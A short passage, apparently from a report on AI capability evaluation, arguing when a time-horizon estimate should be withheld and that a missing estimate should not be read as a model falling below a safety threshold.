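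**Withholding a number** is right when the strongest models have outgrown the test, or when methods disagree and nobody can tell why. AISI's short tasks without a token limit are an example. The test can still be informative. A model that passes nearly every task of eight hours or more has very probably crossed an eight-hour threshold on tasks of that kind, even though nobody can calculate its horizon. If the threshold were 40 hours, the same results couldn't show whether the model was above or below it, and "no reliable estimate" should not count as "below". The developer would have to produce other evidence that the model is below the threshold, or apply the safeguards as if it were above it.
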